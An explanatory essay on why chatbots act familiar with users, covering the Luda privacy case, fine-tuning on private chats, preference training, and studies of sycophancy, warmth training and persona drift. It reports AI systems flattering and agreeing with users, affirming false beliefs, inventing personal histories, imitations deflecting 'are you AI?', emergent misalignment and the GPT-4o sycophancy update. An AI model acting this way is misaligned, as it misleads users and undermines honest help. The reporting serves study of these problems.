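A chatbot that selects replies sends stored sentences, whereas the models described in the first section write a new reply one token at a time. In a typical design, a program converts the conversation so far and every stored sentence into lists of numbers, then sends the sentence whose numbers best fit those of the conversation. Luda was therefore sending strangers sentences that a real woman had once sent to someone else, often someone close to her.

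A system that chooses its replies from private conversations can sound familiar with a user without having learned to. If a woman asked her boyfriend "was it your boss again?", there had presumably been earlier trouble with his boss. When the program sends the same sentence to a new user, "again" still implies earlier trouble, but that trouble happened to another couple. If the program could detect that the user is a stranger, this would help only a little, because it would still have to choose from sentences written largely to friends and partners. Many of those would be harmless ("really?" suits almost anyone), but few would suit a first meeting especially well.

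Selecting replies from a database gives the operator more control than generating them. Scatter Lab could have searched its database and deleted every sentence containing "again", or every street address. A model that generates its replies has no such database to search, because what it learned from the messages is spread across its internal numbers.

A chatbot that selects its replies from stored messages can send someone's address word for word. A chatbot that generates its replies can also reveal private information, because its model can memorise text from its training data and repeat it. The chatbot in *CloneBot* sometimes produced a message containing a TikTok verification code when it was supposed to be speaking as a person.

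#### The fine and the lawsuit

On 28 April 2021 the commission imposed fines and penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of the privacy law. According to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, the violations included processing information about people's sex lives without separate consent and keeping the data of users who had left.

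The commission also found that Scatter Lab had exposed personal details on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. From October 2019 to January 2021, the company had posted AI models there together with 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences. The sentences contained 22 first names and 34 locations, and showed whether people were friends or lovers.

Scatter Lab had relied on a phrase in the terms of its apps, which allowed it to use data for "new service development". The commission decided that users could not have foreseen from this that their messages would help to build a chatbot. The phrase could in any case reach only the person who logged in, although a private chat always has someone else in it. (Shi and colleagues, by contrast, obtained permission from both sides of every conversation they used, and left out messages from anyone who had not agreed.)

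The users' own lawsuit took much longer. In January 2021, about 300 people were preparing to take part, Kang reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in the users' favour on 12 June 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently disguised people's identities and that training the chatbot counted as scientific research.

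The court awarded each plaintiff between 100,000 won (about $73) and 400,000 won. The 2021 fine came to about 172 won for each person whose messages the company used, but only the plaintiffs receive the court's award. Scatter Lab had appealed by July 2025 (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*), and Hogan Lovells lists the case as still under appeal.

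The regulator and the court dealt with consent and privacy, so their findings don't record how often Luda spoke to strangers as if it knew them. The case does show how a company can turn couples' messages into a product for the public. Intimate chats can also be bought, as the sale of Character.AI's chat logs shows.

Scatter Lab now runs Zeta, an app for talking to AI characters. *애플 심사 강화에 다운 막힌 '제타'?* (이, 2026) reported that Zeta averaged 1.29 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, more than any other app of its kind in South Korea. By early November, new users could no longer download it from Apple's App Store, although existing users could keep using it. Neither company has explained why, but Apple had recently tightened its rules on AI content.

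### Replika and the early open-domain chatbots

Replika also began with private messages. Roman Mazurenko, an entrepreneur, died in Moscow in 2015 after a car hit him. His friend Eugenia Kuyda collected texts he had sent to her and others, and her company, Luka, used them to build a chatbot that answered in his style. Replika followed in 2017 and offered each user an artificial friend. Mazurenko's friends who wrote to the first chatbot had known him, so they might remember what an allusion in one of his old messages referred to, whereas Replika's users had no shared past with anyone behind the program.

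Researchers who wanted a chatbot that could talk about anything needed far more text than one person leaves behind. Many used Reddit, a site with thousands of public forums. Others paid crowdworkers to chat in pairs, each playing a character described in a few sentences, as in the PersonaChat dataset. Facebook trained Blender, a chatbot it released in 2020, on a mixture of such sources. The people in this data were mostly strangers or new acquaintances, so by the relationship formula, a model trained on it should learn to be sociable and talk about itself more than to presume a shared past.

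In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) found many claims in such data that only a human could truthfully make. They took about 100 short exchanges from each of nine sources and asked people to imagine that a machine had given the reply, then judge whether it could truthfully say that. A machine could not truthfully say "that movie made me cry", for example. The table shows the results for seven of the sources.

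| Source | Where the replies came from | Judged impossible for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat personas | Single sentences describing invented people | About half |
| Blender | A chatbot's replies to a person | About a third |
| Multi-Session Chat | Crowdworkers playing characters and getting to know each other | About 30% |
| Reddit | Posts on 100 busy forums | About 20% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Crowdworkers discussing an article | About 14% |
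| Empathetic Dialogues | Crowdworkers listening to someone's feelings | About 10% |
| MultiWOZ | Help with tasks such as booking a restaurant | Almost none |

The figures are rough, because each reply had only about four raters and Gros and colleagues discarded more than half of the surveys for answers that seemed careless. Still, the differences between sources are large. The low figure for Empathetic Dialogues shows that a listener can respond sympathetically to someone's feelings while making almost no claims to a body, a family or a past. Training data can therefore be warm without including a made-up human life.

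The raters judged claims about the speaker, so the study leaves out claims about the user, such as "you always cry at films". Private conversations should contain many more such claims than Reddit does.

Newer models still invent a past for themselves. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) describes tests of a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. When users shared an experience and asked the model to respond in kind, it invented personal history, such as having volunteered on a crisis line for young people, in nearly 40% of turns. The rate was 22% with a plain assistant prompt, so role-play instructions cannot account for all of the invented history. An explicit instruction could remove the behaviour. An earlier version of the test found almost none of it because users asked for support without inviting the model to share anything.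 The experiment does not identify which part of the model's training produced the habit.

Dialogues written by language models are another possible source of familiarity. In *REALTALK* (Lee, Maharana and colleagues, 2025), ten people aged 18 to 25 each exchanged messages with two partners for about three weeks. Intimacy built up gradually, even though the instructions were to chat as friends would. Conversations in a comparable collection generated by language models often started out intimate, stayed mostly positive and showed too much empathy even on unhappy subjects. A developer who trains a chatbot on such dialogues may give it an overly close manner without using anyone's private messages. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the comparison involves only ten human conversations and the program that scored intimacy was trained on Twitter posts.

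### How narrow training can change a whole persona

A developer who fine-tunes a model on affectionate messages may change more than its affection, because training on a narrow kind of example can alter behaviour well beyond it. For example, Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

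In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the wider change did not appear. The code was equally flawed in both experiments, but here the assistant was helping with a lesson instead of behaving badly by slipping flaws into someone's program. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would write the examples, as well as how to write them.

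The relationship formula can also describe this if *r* stands for the speaker's character. A model can predict affectionate messages better by giving more weight to the kinds of people who send them, and such people have jobs, bodies and memories of the person they are writing to. Training on pet names might therefore also make the model more likely to claim a daily life or a past shared with the user. This goes well beyond the finding of Betley and colleagues, who studied harmful behaviour, not familiarity.

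Training a model on one person's chats changes several of its habits at once. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one of each participant's two conversations, had it write that participant's messages in the other, and compared each message with the real one. Matches on whether a message contained a grounding act, such as a follow-up question, rose from 40% to 62%. Matches on whether the speaker reflected on their own thoughts or feelings rose from 62% to 77%, and the model's level of empathy also moved closer to the person's. The measure counts matches, so it doesn't show whether the model asked more questions or fewer. The results suggest that private chats can teach a model when a particular person checks what someone means, as well as teaching it to allude to things.

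Fine-tuning did not improve intimacy. Lee and colleagues argue that intimacy arises between two people and so cannot be learned from one person's style. There are also simpler explanations. Before fine-tuning, the model was already close to the real level of intimacy, which left little room for improvement, and the training conversations were between new acquaintances. Messages between long-term couples might have had a different effect.

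### Models tuned on one person's messages

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate how well a model learns to write like someone's friend from how much it learns of what the friend knows. The study used 72,652 of a volunteer's private messages from about ten years. The researchers fine-tuned one version of a fairly small model on the messages, gave another a way to look up relevant messages or stored memories, and combined both methods in a third. Judges then ranked the models' answers to a question, with the volunteer's real answer mixed in, by how likely each was to have come from the volunteer.

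Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and they chose the real answer most often. Five others were strangers who had read only a basic profile, and they preferred the answers of one version with stored memories and no fine-tuning to the volunteer's own. Evidently, a reply can seem right for a particular person to strangers but not to that person's friends. With so few judges and only one volunteer, this difference between friends and strangers matters more than the exact rankings.

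Fine-tuning helped most in everyday chat, where it made the model brief and informal like the volunteer. Access to past messages helped more with opinions and preferences. When Guo and colleagues asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned version answered "mysteries and sci-fi" in the volunteer's style, while a version with access to past messages gave a specific title, *The Lord of the Rings*, but sounded less like the volunteer. Versions that combined both methods did best with the friends. On this evidence, fine-tuning on private messages mainly reproduces a way of speaking, and a model needs some form of memory to get the facts right.

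Shi and colleagues built imitations of 12 people and had 114 participants who knew those people chat live for three minutes with either the real person or an imitation. The best fine-tuned model passed as the person in 44% of its conversations, compared with 25% for the best model that had only instructions, a sample of messages and a memory. The real people passed 71% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 examples matched the best result without fine-tuning. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

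The 44% pass rate came from a model with both fine-tuning and an elaborate memory of the person's life. The same fine-tuned model without any memory passed 42% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. So in a three-minute chat, the person's manner alone was almost as convincing as manner and memory together, even to people who knew them. Memory made the imitations more convincing when the conversation turned to personal experiences. On general topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, ratings were slightly lower with memory, and the models sometimes forced in a remembered detail where it didn't fit.

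Participants could often expose an imitation by asking about something current, such as a recent football match or where the person was at that moment. The models could imitate years of messages but had no access to what was happening that day. Asking "are you AI?" worked much less well, because the models stayed in character and deflected the question.

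## Why training on people's preferences makes assistants presume and befriend

An assistant can presume things about a user even if its developer never trained it on private chats, because its base model learned from plenty of writing between friends. Later training can make it answer like a friend more or less often. Preference optimisation seems to discourage questions and reward agreement. It is less clear whether this training also rewards affection, which developers often add on purpose.

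### Why questions lose comparisons

Much of the evidence about the questions chatbots ask comes from *Grounding Gaps*, a 2023 study by Shaikh and colleagues. They took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity, and had GPT-3.5 write messages in place of the human expert. GPT-4 labelled any follow-up questions, clarifying questions and acknowledgements.

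The overall result was 77.5% fewer grounding acts than people produced, but the gap varied a lot between types of conversation. In the English lessons, the model asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did. In the emotional-support conversations, human supporters asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages, and the model did so in 11%. The supporters asked a clarifying question in 3% of their messages, and the model never asked one.

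A chatbot that asked something in every message would be tiresome, so Shaikh and colleagues also checked whether the model and the human used grounding acts at the same points. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of messages on which the two match, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would match by chance. Suppose both ask a question in 28% of their messages. By chance they would match on 0.28² + 0.72² of them, or about 60%. If they match on 75%, κ is 0.15/0.40, or about 0.38. Shaikh and colleagues found roughly this level between two people. Between GPT-3.5 and the human experts, κ averaged 0.11 for follow-up questions and for acknowledgements, and almost zero for clarifying questions.

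To find out which stage of training was responsible, they trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and tested ten saved copies from each stage. Fine-tuning on example dialogues had no measurable effect on κ, but κ fell for all three grounding acts as preference optimisation went on. The number of grounding acts changed less consistently. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages to 16%, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%, so in this model mainly the timing got worse. In a second group of models, κ fell by about 40% and grounding acts also became rarer.

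The preference data may explain this. In UltraFeedback, the collection that Shaikh and colleagues used for Mistral, 13.77% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. This count is crude because it includes any kind of question. Another language model made the judgements in UltraFeedback, so the percentages don't directly show what people like. But the result was similar for the second group of models, whose training data included human preferences.

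A gap of less than five percentage points may look too small to matter, but training can magnify it. Preference optimisation usually assumes that every answer has a score *r*, and that the difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

In theory, training leads to a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to

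P_old(answer) × e^(*r*/β)

where P_old is the answer's probability before this stage, and β sets how closely the model must keep to its old behaviour. Suppose raters choose an answer with a question over one without it 43% of the time, which is roughly the tilt in UltraFeedback. Including a question then lowers the score by ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28. If β is 0.1, a common setting, the odds of asking shrink by a factor of e^2.8, or about 17. A model that used to ask a question in 30% of its replies would end up asking one in about 2.5%.

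Real training falls well short of this limit, as Mistral's drop from 20% to 16% shows. A question may also lower the score in one conversation and raise it in another. But the calculation shows that a mild preference among raters can produce a strong habit in a model.

Raters may have disliked questions because they were judging one reply at a time. If a user writes "I can't face tomorrow" and the chatbot asks "What's happening tomorrow?", the value of the question depends on what the user says next and how the chatbot responds, and the rater sees neither. The reply "You always get through it" offers comfort immediately. Shaikh and colleagues also blame training on single replies, but they did not test this by having people rate whole conversations.

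### Measurements on later models

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of real conversations with OpenAI's models and Bing Chat. The models asked for clarification in 2% of their messages, and users in 6% of theirs. Users also asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models. These comparisons are limited because users and assistants have different jobs. In a third set of conversations, a person played the assistant and also asked for clarification 2% of the time. But those conversations were about tasks such as booking a restaurant, which probably left less to clarify.

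Users' later behavior is more informative. They corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages to the models, compared with 3% when a person played the assistant. In one of the logs, nearly 11% of sessions were repeat attempts at something the user had tried within the past half hour.

The logs also contained too many acknowledgements, whereas GPT-3.5 had produced too few in the earlier study. This difference probably comes from the definitions. *Grounding Gaps* counted only messages that did nothing but acknowledge, while the later study also counted an "I understand" at the start of a long answer. If the assistant then guesses, that opening makes matters worse because it implies that no question was necessary.

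Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 real opening requests. For each one, a model had to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or answer, whichever suited the request. Models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly 23% of the time on average, less than the 33% expected from guessing. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and on 2% of those that did. However, the researchers chose the requests with a program that predicted how the user would continue, and its predictions were only modestly better than chance, so some of the questions the models didn't ask may not have been needed.

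Models rarely ask what a user means by an ambiguous question, even though they can often recognise the ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. (They also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, so this overstates their judgement somewhat.) When asked the questions directly, the models nearly always answered, and none asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time. They asked even less often when given relevant passages from Wikipedia. Su and Cardie think that training rewards a direct answer over an admission of doubt. This fits the evidence from *Grounding Gaps*, but they did not test it by varying the training, and the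 models they used were already old, with GPT-4.1 the newest from OpenAI.

The results for newer models are mixed. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that reasoning models asked more questions than the previous generation, but in *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions than the coding tasks required. Letting models reason first improved their code without making them ask more. Coding requests differ greatly from a user confiding something about tomorrow, and newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

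Telling a model to ask more questions is not enough. In *Grounding Gaps*, such an instruction raised the share of GPT-3.5's messages with follow-up questions from 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for humans, but did little to improve their timing. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models given only instructions either asked about every query or asked vague questions that failed to get the missing information.

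They had more success by changing what training rewards. Their method calculates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and scores the model's question by the difference in log probability. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the question scores ln 4, or about 1.4. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the question scores zero. A separate reward teaches the model when to ask. A fairly small model trained this way did better than the strongest competing method on three tests. The method needs a known correct answer, so it suits factual questions but not messages like "I can't face tomorrow."

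Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Is That Clear?* that assistants increasingly ask users clarifying questions before making a recommendation. To test how this affects people, they gave 180 participants everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the stated requirements.

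Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, even when they were faulty. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. The questions may not fully explain these results, because the recommendations in this group also matched the preferences people had just stated. Still, a grounding act can evidently make people feel understood when the assistant has ignored something they said. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the related point that a model may produce grounding acts without any common ground developing.

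### Guessing that the user wants reassurance

When a model answers a personal question without asking what the user wants, its answer often suits someone looking for comfort. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) had models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro write the three most likely descriptions of the person who sent a message. For requests for personal advice, the most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation", which appeared in 12% to 16% of the models' outputs.

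A model could write down a guess about the user without the guess affecting its answer, so Cheng and colleagues looked inside two Llama models. They trained a probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers, to predict how strongly the model would rate the user as wanting, say, emotional support. They then added the probe's weights to those internal numbers, or subtracted them, while the model wrote its answer. Adding the weights made the answers more validating, and subtracting them made the answers less so. This is good evidence that something closely tied to the guess affects the answer, but the weights may also capture other features of emotional messages. In a different model, *Social Priors* (2026) found a correlation of 0.31 between the stated guess and the amount of validation, weaker than the average of 0.62 that Cheng and colleagues had found.

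Cheng and colleagues trace the guess to training on human conversation, because people expect different things from a person and from a machine. They showed crowdworkers messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance. The crowdworkers chose reassurance or comfort 94% of the time when they thought of the message as one person's question to another, but 58% of the time when they imagined asking an AI the same question. The wording of the two tasks may explain part of this gap, since one asked what the writer was seeking and the other asked what the participant would expect to receive. The researchers tested only finished chat models, so we can't tell from their results how much of the habit came from the original training text and how much from preference optimisation.

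### Agreement and ratings

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured it by how often a reply approves of something the user has done or plans to do. Across 11 models from seven developers, the replies approved 49% more often than people did.

The study included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided against the writer, and the models still sided with the writer in 51% of them. In one example that The Decoder reports, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top reply on Reddit said that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

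Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was likewise either approving or disapproving.

People rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. In the live conversations, those who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, half of those with an approving chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

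One of the experiments also separated agreement from friendliness by presenting each kind of reply in a warm, human-like version and a neutral, machine-like one. The tone had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. It also had no significant overall effect on how they rated the quality of the reply or whether they would return to the chatbot. People favored replies that took their side, even when the chatbot sounded like a machine.

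This fits the comparisons scored with HumT, in which the preferred answers sounded slightly less human than the rejected ones. So ratings of single answers explain agreement well but endearments rather poorly. The *Science* study compared approval only with disapproval, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. It therefore doesn't show whether people would also have preferred approval to a sympathetic question about what had happened. All the participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may react differently to a chatbot that takes their side.

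### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described what happened when it gave users' reactions more influence over a product. On 25 April 2025 it began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. (The protests when it retired GPT-4o altogether belong to a later part of the story.)

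The update combined several changes, including changes to memory, newer training data, and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

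An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward counts for 90% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If it counts for 70%, the flattering reply wins by 0.69 to 0.68, even though the individual scores are the same and users' ratings count for only 30%.

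*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's testers had instructions to check tone and style but none to check for sycophancy. Even so, some of them felt that the model was slightly "off". The company released it anyway because users had liked it in A/B tests, which compare how different groups respond to two versions of a product. Those tests were open to the same error as the training, since both relied on users' immediate reactions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A later four-week trial found that first impressions also overstated the lasting appeal of friendliness.

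This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and outsiders can't repeat the training to check it. It is also more about flattery and agreement than familiarity. A chatbot that supports whatever a user says may well sound like a loyal friend, but OpenAI did not report how often the model referred to a friendship or a shared past.

### Training a chatbot to keep its users

A company can also reward a chatbot for keeping people talking, without asking them to rate anything. Chai Research, which runs a companion app, described such a system in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). The company trained a reward model on signs of engagement, such as whether a conversation continued. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the reward model picked one. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the system lengthened conversations by up to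 70%. For a chatbot built on GPT-J, a small open model, it also raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%.

The underlying language model stayed the same, so choosing among its drafts was enough to produce these gains. Rewarding longer conversations could encourage questions that a rating of a single answer might not. "And what did she say then?" gives the user no information, but it invites another message. A chatbot that learns from the length of conversations might therefore ask many follow-up questions and seem very interested in the user. This is an inference, because the published results show gains in length and retention but don't include counts of questions or claims of friendship. They also don't show that users felt better after longer conversations.

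### The warmth experiment

In the *Science* study, the researchers could give the same judgement in a warm or neutral tone. Changing only the tone is harder when training a model to be warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tried to change only how models expressed themselves and found that the models also made more mistakes.

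The researchers started with about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. After filtering out offensive material, they sampled 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies, balanced across factual, technical, creative and other requests. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply to be warmer, under instructions to keep the exact meaning and the facts. The new versions had more informal language, validation, expressions of empathy and uses of "we".

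Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. After two passes through the data, all five sounded much warmer, according to both human raters and the measure of social closeness that accompanies HumT. The researchers tested each model before and after this training, using four sets of questions on general trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

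The warm models made more errors on all four tasks. The paper's summary gives the increase as 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points, ranging from 4.9 for trivia to 8.6 for medicine. The larger figures better describe the worst combinations of model, question and context. Even the average increase is serious, because the original models were wrong only 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task.

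Adding a personal remark to the question could widen the gap. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference, and admiration for it narrowed the gap to 5.2 points. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the gap was 11 points. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling low says they think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

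Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible:

- **General ability.** Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. The exception was Llama-8b, the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.
- **Length.** The warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters on average compared with 877. Allowing for this reduced the average gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
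- **Cold training.** The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be blunt and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.
- **Instructions.** Telling three of the original models to be warm, with no further training, also tended to reduce accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

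The cold models are perhaps the most important of these checks, because they should have become worse too if fine-tuning on rewritten conversations were itself harmful. The stable test scores suggest that most of the warm models still had the knowledge they needed but used it less reliably in conversation.

The relationship formula from the previous section may help explain this. In the writing that models learn from, people who sound warm are often comforting someone, and they may let a mistake pass to avoid hurting that person. Training a model to sound like such people could also make it behave like them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest something similar, and add that earlier preference optimisation may have taught the models to put harmony ahead of correctness, a tendency that warm training then amplified. Their experiment does not show which explanation is right.

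The study also leaves some doubt about whether the training examples changed only in tone. GPT-4o added validation, among other features, and "your worry makes complete sense" is close to agreement. The researchers compared a random sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals, which would catch a common fault but could miss a rare one. The study shows that a fairly ordinary way of making a model warmer also made it less accurate, even though the instructions were to preserve the facts. It doesn't prove that a model can't be both warm and accurate.

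All five models date from 2024, and commercial developers train theirs in more elaborate ways, which might prevent the problem. The test questions have definite answers, unlike most of what people confide to a chatbot. Messages that combine sadness, a factual question and a mistaken belief may also be uncommon. On the other hand, the training conversations were ordinary, and a companion app might train on much more intimate material. The study did not test whether warm models also presume more about a user's life. A model that tends to agree with users rather than correct them might well reassure them rather than ask a question, but that needs a separate experiment.

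### Character training

Developers also choose how friendly a model should be. In character training, they decide on traits such as curiosity, directness or warmth and train the model to show them. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this from role play, in which a model takes the part of a particular person or of someone in a job, such as a tutor. After character training, the model still presents itself as an AI assistant but has a different manner. The warmth experiment was a simple version of character training, with one trait and one round of fine-tuning.

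Anthropic described a fuller method in *Claude's Character* (2024). Developers write each character trait as a short first-person statement. The model generates user messages relevant to a trait, writes several replies to each, and ranks the replies by how well they fit the trait. These rankings become the data for preference optimisation. Researchers check how each trait changes the model's behaviour and adjust the wording. The calculations can be much the same as in training on raters' choices, but the preferences come from a written description of a character. Nothing in this procedure would automatically correct a character that people disliked.

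The companies have been open about wanting some warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues quote OpenAI's aim that its models should be "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic's aim of a "warm relationship" with users. In the same statement, Anthropic says people should understand that Claude is an AI without deep or lasting feelings for them, and should not see the relationship as more than it is. A chatbot could fit this whole description by being kind without claiming to be a friend, but describing a character doesn't guarantee that the trained model will behave that way.

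Character training could explain why chatbots express affection even though ratings of single answers do not seem to reward it. In the donated chat histories, ChatGPT's rate of anthropomorphic behaviour roughly doubled after the middle of 2024. Character training might explain that too, but so might a change in how heavily OpenAI weighted users' reactions, or some other change in training. OpenAI has not published enough about its training for outsiders to tell these possible causes apart.

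## What a model picks up about the user during use

Whatever its training, a chatbot's model starts with no information about a new user. It can then pick up information from how the user writes, what the user tells it, and notes that the product keeps between chats. A conversation can also change how the model speaks without giving it much more information about the user, though to the user this can look the same as the model learning about them.

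### Guesses from the user's wording

A model predicts text better if it takes account of who is probably writing. Suppose a user types "mum's doing my head in and I've got mocks tomorrow". Mocks are practice exams in British schools, so the writer is probably British and about 15 to 18, although the user mentions neither age nor country. The model can make this guess because the people who complain about mocks in its training text are mostly British teenagers. The relationship formula also describes this kind of guess, with *r* standing for the writer's age or nationality. The guess can affect the reply without being stated, for instance through British spelling and advice on revision.

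Such guesses can be fairly good. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot in place of their usual one for two weeks, during which they sent an average of 90 messages each. Two models then read each student's conversation and described the student's politics and personality, and the students rated the descriptions. On politics, GPT-4.1 Mini was somewhat accurate for 71% of the students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. In some of the remaining cases the model declined to guess, which both models did far more often about politics than about personality.

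The personality descriptions scored higher, but those scores are weaker evidence because a sentence like "you avoid conflict but stand up for yourself when it matters" would seem accurate to almost anyone. In a stricter test, students would pick their own description out of several written about different people.

Wording can also reveal things that users don't think of as information. Attachment anxiety is a tendency to fear abandonment and seek reassurance in close relationships. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured it with a standard questionnaire in 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25. A program counted different kinds of words in 19,930 short messages from the 105 users who had usable chat histories.

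Users with more attachment anxiety used more words for feelings (a correlation of 0.31), more words such as "I" and "my" (0.28) and more language about the future (0.28). Attachment avoidance, or discomfort with closeness, showed no reliable pattern. In a sample of messages from the most anxious users, only 13% were personal, such as "Can you please love me?", while 59% asked for homework or technical help.

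You can't infer much about one person from a correlation of 0.31. If both measures follow bell curves, guessing that people who use more feeling words than the typical user are also more anxious, and everyone else less anxious, would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even that would require a good number of messages, since the study averaged about 190 per person. Single messages can mislead, because "I can't face tomorrow" and "I'm making soup tomorrow" both contain an "I" and refer to the future. Wang and colleagues also did not test whether ChatGPT itself detects attachment anxiety or responds to it.

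The questionnaire results suggest why it would matter if a model picked up on a user's anxiety. More anxious users trusted ChatGPT more and reported more emotional engagement with it, a measure that includes feeling understood, but they were not significantly more worried about relying on it.

### How a conversation moves the model's persona

As a conversation goes on, the user supplies more facts, which the model can use as long as they remain in the text it receives. If the user mentioned a job interview ten minutes ago, "Is it the interview?" is a sensible reply to "I can't face tomorrow". The conversation can also affect the model's persona, the character in which it replies.

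In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure how close a model is to its usual assistant character. They told three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in every role. They averaged each model's internal numbers over its answers in each role, and did the same for its answers as itself. Subtracting the average of all the roles from the model's usual average gave a direction. They named it the Assistant Axis and used a reply's position along it as the measure.

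The researchers pushed the models along this direction to check that it mattered. Models pushed away from the assistant end took on other identities more readily. Qwen, playing an economist, normally explained that it was a language model, but after a push in that direction it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to their usual character when the subject was coding or writing. They moved away from it when a user worked through emotional problems or discussed whether AI could be conscious. Four kinds of message tended to move them:

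- confiding something painful
- pressing the model to reflect on its own nature
- asking what its experience feels like
- asking for creative writing in a particular voice

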